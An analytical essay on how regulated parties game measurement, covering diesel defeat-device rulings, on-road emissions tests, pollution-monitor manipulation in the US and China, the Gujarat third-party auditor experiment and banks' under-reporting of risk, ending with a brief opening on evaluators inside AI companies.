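In December 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that protecting an engine from clogging or ageing does not justify a defeat device. The device must prevent an immediate risk of damage that would make the car dangerous to drive. In July 2022 the court added that even a device that meets this test is illegal if it operates for most of the year in normal driving. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the court considered temperatures below 15°C normal in the EU. Volkswagen replied that the temperature window in the cars concerned began at 10°C and that EGR stayed fully active even below that.

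In August 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a carmaker remains liable for an illegal device even if a public authority approved the car (*A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability*, 2025). National courts may cap a buyer's compensation at 15 per cent of the price, as long as this still covers the loss. Volkswagen expected the ruling to have little effect because few cases were still pending in Germany, according to Claims Journal's *Volkswagen Liable for Defeat Devices, Top EU Court Rules* (2025).

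In England, about 1.6 million people sued several manufacturers. The first trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. The judge, Sara Cockerill, defined a defeat device more narrowly than the EU court had. According to the press summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), published on 10 July, the device must sense some feature of the test in order to make the emissions controls work better during it. Showing that the controls work less well on the road is not enough.

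On that definition, the judge upheld only two of 38 allegations, according to Transport Topics' *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case*. One concerned a coolant temperature setting in some Mercedes cars. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) adds that, in the judge's view, this device did not make the emission controls less effective. English law can therefore prohibit a device that adds no pollution and allow a setting that adds a great deal, if nobody designed that setting around the test.

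A test of purpose protects engineers who made an honest compromise between clean air and a durable engine. But it requires proof of what a manufacturer intended, which is much harder to obtain than a measurement. The High Court also found no entirely satisfactory way to isolate how much NOx a particular setting added. It said that most of the allegations would have failed even under a broader definition of a defeat device, although each lead manufacturer would then have had at least one in its cars.

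These questions remain open. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that the judge refused permission to appeal in October 2026, so the claimants must ask the Court of Appeal directly. Their lawyers intend to do so, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026). Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes has told a London court it owes buyers nothing because they lost nothing. An Austrian court has asked the EU court how the definition applies to cars with both EGR and SCR (*Request for a preliminary ruling from the Landesgericht Steyr (Austria)*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

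Regulators can avoid some of this trouble by defining the exceptions before anyone uses them. Meyer and colleagues note that American and European law allowed similar exceptions, but only the American authorities published detailed guidance on the exceptions' limits. They credit that guidance with making enforcement possible in the United States. In Europe, manufacturers' claims about engine protection went largely unchallenged.

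### Moving the test onto the road

The manufacturer's purpose matters much less when the limit applies on the road. From 2017 Europe required new car models to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test, using portable instruments like those in California. The trip lasts about 90 minutes or more and includes town and motorway driving. The rules specify ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style rather than a speed for every second, so software cannot simply match the drive to a published schedule. At first the rules allowed a diesel car to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

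The best check on the result comes from *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon* (Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues, 2025), a study of vehicles on Slovenian roads in 2011, 2017 and 2023. The researchers drove an instrumented car behind each vehicle, for about a minute and a half on average in 2017 and 2023, and sampled its exhaust plume. They used the registration plate to find the vehicle's age and fuel, which let them work out its emission standard.

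The exhaust thins out before it reaches the instruments, but NOx and carbon dioxide thin out equally, so their ratio stays the same. Almost all the carbon in the fuel becomes carbon dioxide, which shows how much fuel the car burned:

NOx per kg of fuel = extra NOx ÷ (extra CO₂ × 12/44) × 0.86

By weight, carbon makes up 12/44 of carbon dioxide and 0.86 of diesel. Suppose the plume contains 1 milligram of extra NOx for every 440 milligrams of extra carbon dioxide. That carbon dioxide holds 120 milligrams of carbon, which came from about 140 milligrams of fuel. The car therefore emits about 7.2 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel.

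This was close to the median of 7.1 grams for Euro 6b cars, the last diesels that Europe approved without a road test. The median for later cars, built to the Euro 6c and 6d standards, was 86 per cent lower. The uncertainty in a single reading, about a quarter either way, is much too small to explain that difference.

The 86 per cent figure compares one group of cars with another, not diesel pollution in 2011 with diesel pollution in 2023. Over that period, the median for all diesel cars and small vans fell by only 43 per cent, from 15.4 to 8.9 grams, because many older ones were still on the road.

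The laboratory limit for NOx was the same for Euro 6b, 6c and 6d, so a stricter limit cannot explain the improvement. Earlier, between Euro 3 and Euro 6b, the EU had cut the limit for diesel cars by 84 per cent without adding a road test. The cleanest quarter of cars improved over those standards, but Ježek Brecelj and colleagues found no significant change among the dirtiest quarter. They compared only a handful of standards, so they could have missed a modest improvement, though hardly one of 84 per cent.

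Other things changed at about the same time:

- **Equipment.** More diesel cars had SCR. But SCR had already helped to cut NOx from lorries several years earlier, while Euro 6b cars stayed dirty. Manufacturers probably fitted and used better equipment partly because of the road test, so this is less a rival explanation than a description of how the test worked.
- **The laboratory test.** Europe also replaced its old laboratory schedule with a more realistic one. The study cannot separate the effects of the two tests.
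- **The scandal.** Fines, prosecutions and public attention gave manufacturers other reasons to clean up their cars.
- **Age.** The newer cars had less wear. Yet Euro 6b cars were no cleaner in 2017, when they were nearly new, than in 2023.
- **Weather.** Euro 6c and 6d cars could appear only in the 2023 measurements, which took place in May at average daily temperatures of 12 to 18°C. The study does not show how they perform in a frost.

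The road test was probably a major cause of the improvement, but it may not account for the whole 86 per cent drop. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the newer group was only part of a 2023 sample of 122 diesel cars and small vans. Ježek Brecelj and colleagues compare their results with those of a separate project, which used roadside sensors and measured about 7.5 grams for the earlier Euro 6 cars and 2.0 for the later ones, a drop of 73 per cent.

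The road test has limits too. Meyer and colleagues note that it leaves out some steep climbs and hard driving, and that manufacturers have to show compliance only for a car's first five years or 100,000 kilometres. A manufacturer could still tune a car to the permitted ranges. Following cars without warning is a useful check because neither the driver nor the manufacturer can prepare for it. It can also reveal cheating by owners, some of whom avoid buying the fluid by fitting devices that send false signals to the SCR system.

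The United States made its tests unpredictable in a different way. In September 2015 the EPA wrote to manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported. Officials declined to tell manufacturers what the tests would be.

### The diesel cars still in use

A better test for new cars does not reduce emissions from cars already sold. Manufacturers sold about 53 million Euro 5 and early Euro 6 diesels in Europe from 2009 to 2019. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) estimates that 16 million cars with suspicious emissions were still in use in Europe and the United Kingdom, 11 million of them with extreme emissions. Owners have also exported many used cars, mainly to Eastern Europe and West Africa.

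Recalls seem to have helped only a little. By July 2018 Volkswagen had repaired about 80 per cent of the cars it recalled in the EU. Meyer and colleagues report that authorities never retested many of the recalled cars, or never published the results. The few available results suggest the repairs did not bring emissions below the limit.

The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research organisation, used modelling to estimate that excess emissions from cars with suspected defeat devices caused 124,000 premature deaths in Europe and the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2024, according to the ICCT. Its estimate for 2009 to 2050 is 205,000, so about 81,000 of those deaths would occur after 2024.

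Nobody can count these deaths directly. A model has to estimate how much extra NOx the cars emitted, how it spread and how much it raised the risk of dying, and an error at any stage changes the total. The estimate also includes cars that are only suspected of having illegal devices. If courts decide that some of their settings were legal, that will reduce the number of illegal devices but not the damage the pollution did.

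### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed driver

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery or on petrol, so its official carbon dioxide figure depends on an assumption about how far people drive on each. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and nothing on its battery. If the rules assume that owners drive 80 per cent of the distance on the battery, the official figure is 30 grams per kilometre. If owners actually drive 30 per cent of the distance on the battery, the car emits 105 grams per kilometre, 3.5 times the official figure.

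The European Commission found the same ratio in 2024, when it published fuel data from plug-in hybrids first registered in 2021. These cars look cleaner than they are even without a defeat device. Laboratory tests can measure both kinds of driving accurately and still produce a misleading average, because the error comes from the assumed mix of the two. Manufacturers benefit because the EU uses the official figures to decide whether they have met their carbon dioxide targets.

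The EU has started to correct the assumption. For a car that can travel about 60 kilometres on its battery, rules that began to apply to new models in 2025 cut the share of driving assumed to be electric from about 80 per cent to about half. A second correction lowers it to about a third from 2027. Carmakers' associations have campaigned against the second correction since 2025, arguing that it would make plug-in hybrids much less useful for meeting their targets. The campaign group Transport & Environment wants to keep the correction and calculated that newer plug-in hybrids emit nearly five times their official figure. The dispute continued in 2026 while the EU was revising its carbon dioxide rules for cars.

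New cars in the EU now record how much fuel they use, so regulators could base the assumed share on actual driving and update it regularly. That would also give manufacturers a reason to care whether customers plug the cars in.

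## Deciding where and when to measure: air pollution monitors

Air pollution in a city varies from street to street and from hour to hour. Regulators can't measure all of it, so they have to choose where to put monitors and when to run them. Officials and companies who know these choices can reduce pollution near the monitors while they are running and do nothing about it at other places and times.

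Most of the evidence concerns particulate matter, tiny particles of soot, dust and chemicals that people breathe in. PM10 means particles up to 10 micrometres across, and PM2.5 means those up to 2.5 micrometres. Monitors measure both in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³).

### One day in six

In the United States, the EPA uses monitor readings to decide whether each county meets national limits. In counties that don't, companies that want to add factory capacity must install the technology with the lowest emissions, whatever it costs, and the EPA can block federal money for roads.

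Daily monitoring is expensive too, because most particle monitors draw air through a filter that someone has to collect and send to a laboratory. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run with daily monitoring and $21,000 with monitoring one day in six. From 2001 to 2013, 42 per cent of particle monitors ran one day in six, according to Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021). The EPA set the same monitoring dates for the whole country and published them before each year began.

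Zou checked the other five days with a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and detects particles by how much sunlight they block. Around 1,193 monitoring sites, the air held 1.6 per cent more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends. Particle levels were flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the monitored day.

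The monitoring schedule probably explains the gap, since it is hard to think of anything else that would follow a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same dates, but had no legal limit to enforce. When sites that monitored every sixth day closed, pollution rose on what had been the monitored days, and the gap around those sites disappeared. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitored days without raising them on other days to compensate.

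The average gap in pollution between unmonitored and monitored days was small, but it exceeded 7 per cent when a county's PM2.5 in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 µg/m³. There was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean. If unmonitored days are 7 per cent dirtier, the true average over six days is 5.8 per cent higher than the reading on the monitored day. A county that recorded 14.5 µg/m³ would really have averaged 15.3, which is over the limit. Few counties can have escaped a penalty this way, since the limit applied to a three-year average and the large gaps appeared only after bad months.

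Local governments know last month's readings, but factories rarely do. When local governments expect bad air, they also issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that governments were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The chance on any given day was only about 1 per cent, so the schedule influenced roughly 100 warnings in ten years. Those warnings are evidence that some governments knew the dates and acted on them, but they are far too few to explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which run at about 60 per cent of capacity and can easily postpone a day's work. Zou suspects that local governments coordinated with industry but has no direct evidence.

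More frequent monitoring seemed to narrow the gap Zou found. At sites that ran one day in three, it was less than 0.3 per cent and could have been chance. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that PM2.5 was on average 9 per cent higher when sites on the one-in-three schedule were offline, and 4 per cent higher when daily sites were. Zou used lightly processed satellite readings, while the Inspector General's team combined satellite and model data, according to Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026).

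A daily site has no scheduled days off, so scheduling cannot explain its 4 per cent. Local agencies may switch monitors off when they expect bad air, and Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found signs of such shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. But wildfire smoke, for example, could both pollute the air and disable a monitor. The EPA Office of Inspector General said its results did not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site.

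The watchdog recommended limiting who receives the schedule, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026). EPA's *Sampling Schedule Calendar* now offers dates only up to 2024 and refers anyone who wants later ones to a regional contact. This makes the dates harder for a factory to look up, but local agencies still need them because their staff change the filters. For a similar reason, Zou doubted that a random schedule would stay secret. Continuous monitors avoid the problem, but at the pace Zou observed, they would not fully replace the old PM2.5 monitors until 2035.

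### When officials report their own air

Continuous monitoring leaves no unwatched days, but someone still has to run the monitor and report its readings. In China, the governments whose performance the readings measured originally did both. Since 2005, higher authorities have judged city leaders partly on environmental targets, and promotion depends on such judgements. City leaders also need economic growth, which often comes from polluting factories.

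Until automation began in 2012, city environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or send a lower number. Researchers had already found *bunching* at the pollution index value that separated good days from bad, meaning an excess of reported values just on the rewarded side of that threshold. They could not tell whether bureaus also altered readings far from the threshold.

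Between 2012 and 2014, the central government connected the stations to a network that sent readings to Beijing and the public in real time. Software raised an alert if readings from neighbouring stations diverged. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares the PM10 levels reported by 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after they were connected. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 µg/m³, or 35 per cent of the average level afterwards.

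The jump shows that bureaus had been reporting less PM10 than their instruments measured, because only the route from the instruments to the central government changed so abruptly. Real pollution depends on weather, traffic and industry, which would not be expected to change on the day a bureau connects its stations to a network. The stations kept the same PM10 instruments, and neither the satellite data nor the weather showed a jump. By these figures, the bureaus had left out about a third of the PM10.

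City governments had some freedom over when to switch, so they could have chosen a time of year that hid the jump. But Greenstone and colleagues found a larger jump, of 57 µg/m³, in the 84 cities that waited for the official deadline. Because the deadlines fell on 1 January, when pollution is high, the researchers also compared cities that switched in January 2013 with cities not due to switch for another year. Reported PM10 rose by roughly 24 to 32 per cent in the first group relative to the second, and the difference lasted all year.

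Of 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 showed clear under-reporting, and 12 had jumps in reported pollution of more than 75 µg/m³. Under-reporting was more common in cities that were poorer or had dirtier air. The false figures probably affected how people protected themselves. Online searches for anti-haze masks tripled after the switch, although news coverage of pollution may have increased at the same time.

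As in the earlier model of the site manager, the reported figures got worse when gaming became harder. Anyone relying on the Chinese figures would have concluded that the air had suddenly become much dirtier, when in fact the readings had become more accurate.

### Cleaning the air beside the monitor

Once automation made it harder for bureaus to change the readings, many cities began to clean the air around the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite estimates to compare pollution within 3 kilometres of monitors with pollution further away. Both followed similar trends before automation, but afterwards pollution was 3.2 per cent lower near the monitors.

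Yang and colleagues found 121 policy documents from 72 cities that set out special measures near monitors, including restrictions on coal and traffic. Satellite heat readings suggested that industrial activity was 10.1 per cent less likely within 3 kilometres of a monitor than in unmonitored areas. The air near monitors also became more humid, which is consistent with cities spraying water to settle dust. The difference between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before and in those whose leaders had better prospects of promotion.

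Unlike a false report, this does some good, because people who live near a monitor breathe cleaner air. But the central government judged the whole city by the average of its monitors, and that average now improved more than the city's air did. Yang and colleagues found that automation had only a small effect on pollution across whole cities, and that effect could have been due to chance.

*Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024) gives more favourable evidence. It found that new monitors led local governments to punish more polluters and target enforcement better, and that total pollution fell. Monitors can therefore push officials to clean up a city while prioritising the places that most affect the readings.

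### Hiring the people who run the monitor

Automation protected the readings after they left the instrument, but local staff still had access to the instrument. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low. Elsewhere, staff sprayed water around the sensors.

In late 2015 the environment ministry therefore hired six private firms to run almost all of the roughly 1,500 national stations, and they took over during 2016. The ministry paid the firms itself and assigned each one cities in several provinces, to make close ties with local officials less likely. But it did not stop the firms from doing other business with the cities they monitored. Cities buy equipment and services for additional stations that they run themselves, for instance in industrial zones.

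Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined 431 such contracts between local governments and the six firms. Their main sample is the city-firm pairs that signed at least one contract from 2015 to 2018. In 2015 a pair had a 12.5 per cent chance of signing a contract in any quarter. After the reform, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm that ran the city's national stations than for the other five. The increase came from cities whose party secretary was young enough for promotion at the next national congress, and there was no effect where the secretary was 58 or older.

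Soon after a city signed its first contract with its own operator, reported pollution fell by about 5 per cent for PM2.5, 4 per cent for PM10 and 3 per cent for the overall air quality index. Satellite estimates of PM2.5 barely moved. Cities also became more lenient towards the factories that most affected the readings. A factory's usual chance of an air pollution penalty in a given quarter was only 2.9 per cent. That chance fell by 2.2 percentage points for factories within 15 kilometres of a station, relative to those 30 to 45 kilometres away. More than half of this relative fall came from extra penalties for the distant factories, which tend to be smaller.

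Fisman and colleagues consider several innocent explanations:

- **Familiarity.** A city might simply prefer a firm it has got to know. But contracts increased abruptly after the reform, whereas familiarity should grow slowly, and it would not explain why the readings fell.
- **Compatible equipment.** A city might want the same equipment as the national stations. The one equipment list they obtained contained nothing made by any of the six firms.
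- **Contracts in general.** Cities might sign contracts when they are about to clean up. But readings also fell relative to cities that signed with one of the other five firms at the same time.
- **Reward or extortion.** A city might reward an operator that was already lenient, or an operator might inflate readings until it got a contract. Readings neither fell nor rose noticeably before the contracts.

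They also used rain to look for signs of spraying. Rain washes particles out of the air, so spraying should make less difference in wet weather. The drop in readings after a contract was smaller in rainier periods.

The weakest part of the case is the satellite comparison. Lin Yang, who led the study of cleaning near monitors, points out in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (2026) that a city could have moved pollution from the area around a station to a few kilometres away. The station would then record a real improvement, while a coarse satellite average would stay the same. Fisman and colleagues interpolated their main satellite data to a finer grid, but the original cells are roughly 55 kilometres across, so the data could easily miss such a change. A check with much finer data also found no drop within 5 kilometres of the stations. But the area within 3 kilometres of a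 station is only 36 per cent of the area within 5, so a 5 per cent drop confined to the smaller area would lower the average across the larger one by less than 2 per cent.

Yang also asks why an operator would risk a large central contract for a small local one. But employees of at least one of the six firms did collude with officials. In Linfen in 2018, they blocked air inlets, sprayed sensors and aimed electric fans at them, which lowered readings by 30 to 50 per cent. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and employees of the firm. The contracts are well documented and tampering is a plausible reason for the lower readings, but the evidence does not show how many cities tampered.

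### Did each repair make the readings more accurate?

To compare the stages, it helps to know the average error in the original reports as well as the error on the day of the switch. Greenstone and colleagues estimated this average from the relationship between PM10, satellite data and weather after automation. By their estimate, the true level before automation was 29 per cent higher than the reported one, so the reports were about 22 per cent too low.

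| Stage | How cities lowered the readings | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaus report their own readings | Leaving out or lowering readings | PM10 reports 22 to 35% too low |
| Stations report automatically | Cleaning the air near monitors | PM2.5 3.2% lower near monitors |
| Outside firms run the stations | Probably tampering that the operator tolerated | PM2.5 readings about 5% lower after a contract |

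Automation clearly made the readings more accurate, because the distortion it removed was several times larger than the one that followed, although the figures cover different pollutants and cities and so are not strictly comparable. Even if a city did an average amount of both cleaning around its monitors and tampering with them, its PM2.5 readings would be only about 8 per cent too low, though Linfen shows that a single city could distort its readings far more.

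Whether outsourcing helped is less clear. Nobody has measured how much local staff tampered with the automated stations before 2016, so the 5 per cent has no baseline. Readings probably became more accurate in cities that signed no contract with their operator, because officials there lost direct control of the stations. In the other cities the gain may have been small or temporary. Yang argues that the reform was still worthwhile because it made cheating more expensive. A bureau that could once tamper for free now had to award a contract, and the operator had to risk its business. This lowers *k* in the earlier model.

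Fisman and colleagues estimate, more pessimistically, that collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's benefit in the cities where it occurred. Among cities that started with dirtier air, PM2.5 measured by satellite fell by 0.56 µg/m³ less in those that hired their operator. The range comes from dividing this figure by a benefit of 0.42 to 0.86 µg/m³, but that benefit is Axbard and Deng's estimate for automated monitoring, not for outsourcing. The cities that hired their operators were also larger and more polluted, which may itself have slowed their progress.

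Yang and colleagues recommend that evaluators combine the stations with satellites, mobile monitors and reports from the public. Satellite data worked well as a held-out measure in all these studies, partly because no official's promotion depended on them. Satellites would be harder to tamper with than stations, but if their data became the target, a city could keep its air clean at 10:30, when the satellite that Zou used passes over.

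A simpler fix would be to bar operators from selling anything to the cities they monitor. Fisman and colleagues suggest this but warn that fewer firms might then bid to run the stations. The ministry had already made sure that cities did not pay for the monitoring itself, the kind of payment that an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, had set out to change. But it had overlooked the other ways a city could pay the same firm.

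## Choosing and paying the people who measure

Chinese cities had to find an indirect way to pay the firms that ran their monitors, but in many other industries the party being checked pays the checker openly and legally. Companies hire the accountants who audit their books, and borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. An auditor's report is meant for someone else, such as an investor or a regulator, but the auditor depends on the company it audits for its next contract.

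Strict auditors can lose clients to lenient ones, as can strict certifiers of carbon credits. A client who only wants a clean report will also look for the lowest price, and an auditor can charge the least by writing the report without measuring anything.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose. When the US Congress tightened the rules for auditors in 2002, three former heads of the country's securities regulator recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives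 of third-party auditors, so they tested one in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Cheap audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits in three different seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sends the results to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the rules looked strict in other ways. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

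The prices suggested that many auditors were not doing proper audits. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. The average price among plants that reported one was 24,000 rupees, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The board trusted the reports so little that its reviews were mostly a formality.

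The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 2009 and 2010, a random 233 of them came under new rules and the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the tests and a small profit.
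- **Backchecks.** A *backcheck* is an unannounced repeat measurement that tests the first one. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

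Each reading has a 20 per cent chance of being backchecked, so an auditor who invents one will probably escape. If the checks are independent, the colleges have an 89 per cent chance of checking at least one of ten invented readings. A single mismatch proves little, because pollution varies from week to week, but an auditor whose readings are consistently lower than the backchecks will find that harder to explain.

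Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants still audited under the old rules. The auditors of these plants did not know their work might be checked, and the results did not affect anyone's pay, so the backchecks measured how honest the old system was without influencing it.

### What the backchecks found

The clearest example is suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, which has a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit, but the backchecks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors' readings were also bunched just below the limit, with 73 per cent of plants reported at between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

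| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backchecks in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The backchecks did not bunch, which rules out two innocent causes of bunching. If plants had cut pollution just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet, the backchecks would have bunched too.

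Some plants probably ran their pollution controls only on the day of the audit, since auditors arranged their visits in advance. That would make the audit reading lower than the backcheck even if the auditor was honest. But it does not easily explain why auditors reported fewer plants far below the limit than the backchecks found. Auditors seem to have written down a number just inside the limit by default, even for some plants that were much cleaner, because a proper measurement would have cost money.

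Under the old rules, 44 per cent of backchecks across all pollutants were over the limit, but only about 16 per cent of the auditors' readings were. The audits therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the violations. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but the auditors' readings for soot and dust still bunched below the limit.

### The same auditors under both sets of rules

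The new rules seem to have worked by changing how auditors reported, rather than by attracting better auditors. Duflo and colleagues could check this because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Within these firms, reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The difference across all auditors was 15 points.

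Each firm had the same owners, certificates and income in both settings, so the difference cannot come from its skill or general honesty. Training also looks like a poor remedy, since these firms could already measure pollution and did so when the rules rewarded it. However, when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings with the backchecks to account for real differences in pollution, the improvement was still large but could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

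### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. A standard deviation is the typical spread between readings. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading at these plants was 191 and the limit was 30, so a typical plant could improve that much and still be far over the limit.

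The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Pollution fell mostly at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues link this to the board's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. About 10 per cent of the plants had lost a utility connection in the year before the experiment, so the threat was real. More honest measurement reduced pollution mainly where an honest reading could bring a severe penalty.

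The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme values. They argue that those readings were genuine, since the same plants had polluted heavily before. The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution.

### Why the four parts are hard to separate

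Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part alone. Some parts would probably fail alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, a reputation for leniency would bring in work. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors with too little money to do the tests. A higher fee without backchecks would let them keep the extra and invent the readings as before, since proper work cost an auditor roughly 26,000 rupees more per plant and the new fee was only 21,000 above the old price.

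The results offer some clues about individual parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules drifted down during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, though it may not explain the whole jump, because the researchers also drew a new set of auditors at the start of the year the bonus began. Backchecks may also have had their own effect. After the colleges checked a plant under the old rules, its auditor tended to report more accurately at other such plants.

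The bonus formula averaged the signed differences between audits and backchecks, so an auditor who reported one pollutant too high and another too low could still look accurate. A designer who copies the scheme could instead average the sizes of the differences, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how long the gains last. Plants were still cleaner six months after the final audit, and in 2015 the board used the results to reform its audits across the state. But plants and auditors had only two years to find ways around the rules, and the Chinese cities started giving contracts to their monitoring firms within a few months.

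### Banks that calculate their own risk

Some regulators let a company calculate its own risk instead of having an auditor do it. Banks must fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses, and riskier banks need more of it. In the late 1990s, regulators began letting large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their trading, and later of their loans. A bank knows its own business better than any regulator, but it saves money when its model gives a low estimate of risk.

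The main metric for trading was *value at risk*, the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators set the required capital at a multiple of this figure. They also counted *exceptions*, the days when the actual loss exceeded the reported value. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. The multiplier was 3 for up to four exceptions and rose in steps to 4 for ten or more.

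Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $100 million and its daily gains and losses follow a bell curve. The table shows what the bank gains by reporting a lower figure.

| Reported value at risk | Expected exceptions in a year | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.5 | 3 | $300 million |
| $80 million | About 8 | 3.75 | $300 million |
| $60 million | About 20 | 4 | $240 million |

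If the bank under-reports by a fifth, it needs only $240 million until the exceptions build up, after which it gains nothing. If it under-reports by two-fifths, it still saves money after that point, because the multiplier stops at 4. The main deterrent in that case is the regulator, who can investigate the model or forbid its use.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, compared banks' reported value at risk with their later losses. When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported value at risk substantially more often in the next quarter. The pattern was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress. This is consistent with gaming, because a bank that is short of capital gains the most by reporting less risk. But a market shock could also produce the pattern without any gaming, by destroying capital and making last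 year's model out of date. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a step in the penalty rules that changes how much a bank gains by under-reporting. This test also pointed to deliberate under-reporting.

The evidence on loans is stronger in one respect, because it compares loans whose capital requirements depended on the bank's model with loans still under fixed rules. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could make this comparison because it studied German banks that moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. Loans under the models defaulted more often than the banks had predicted, and banks with more to gain under-reported risk more. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. Interest rates worked as a held-out measure because a bank that set them too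 low to match its model would have lost money.

Regulators have responded by limiting how much a bank can gain from reporting a low figure. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed that a bank's own models may not reduce its total risk-weighted assets, the figure used to set its capital, below 72.5 per cent of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives 100, a bank whose model gives 50 must use 72.5. A bank whose honest figure is 85 can still understate it as 72.5, so the floor limits the damage without removing the motive. The standard formula also treats many safe and risky loans alike, which can encourage banks to pick the riskier ones.

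The European Central Bank also sent inspectors to examine the models themselves. Its review, which ended in 2021, raised risk-weighted assets under the inspected models by about 12 per cent, or 275 billion euros. Some of that increase must have corrected honest mistakes.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers also test their own models and publish reports on the risks, and regulators have few independent measurements to compare with those reports. In 2026 one of the leading companies began letting outside evaluators work inside its offices.

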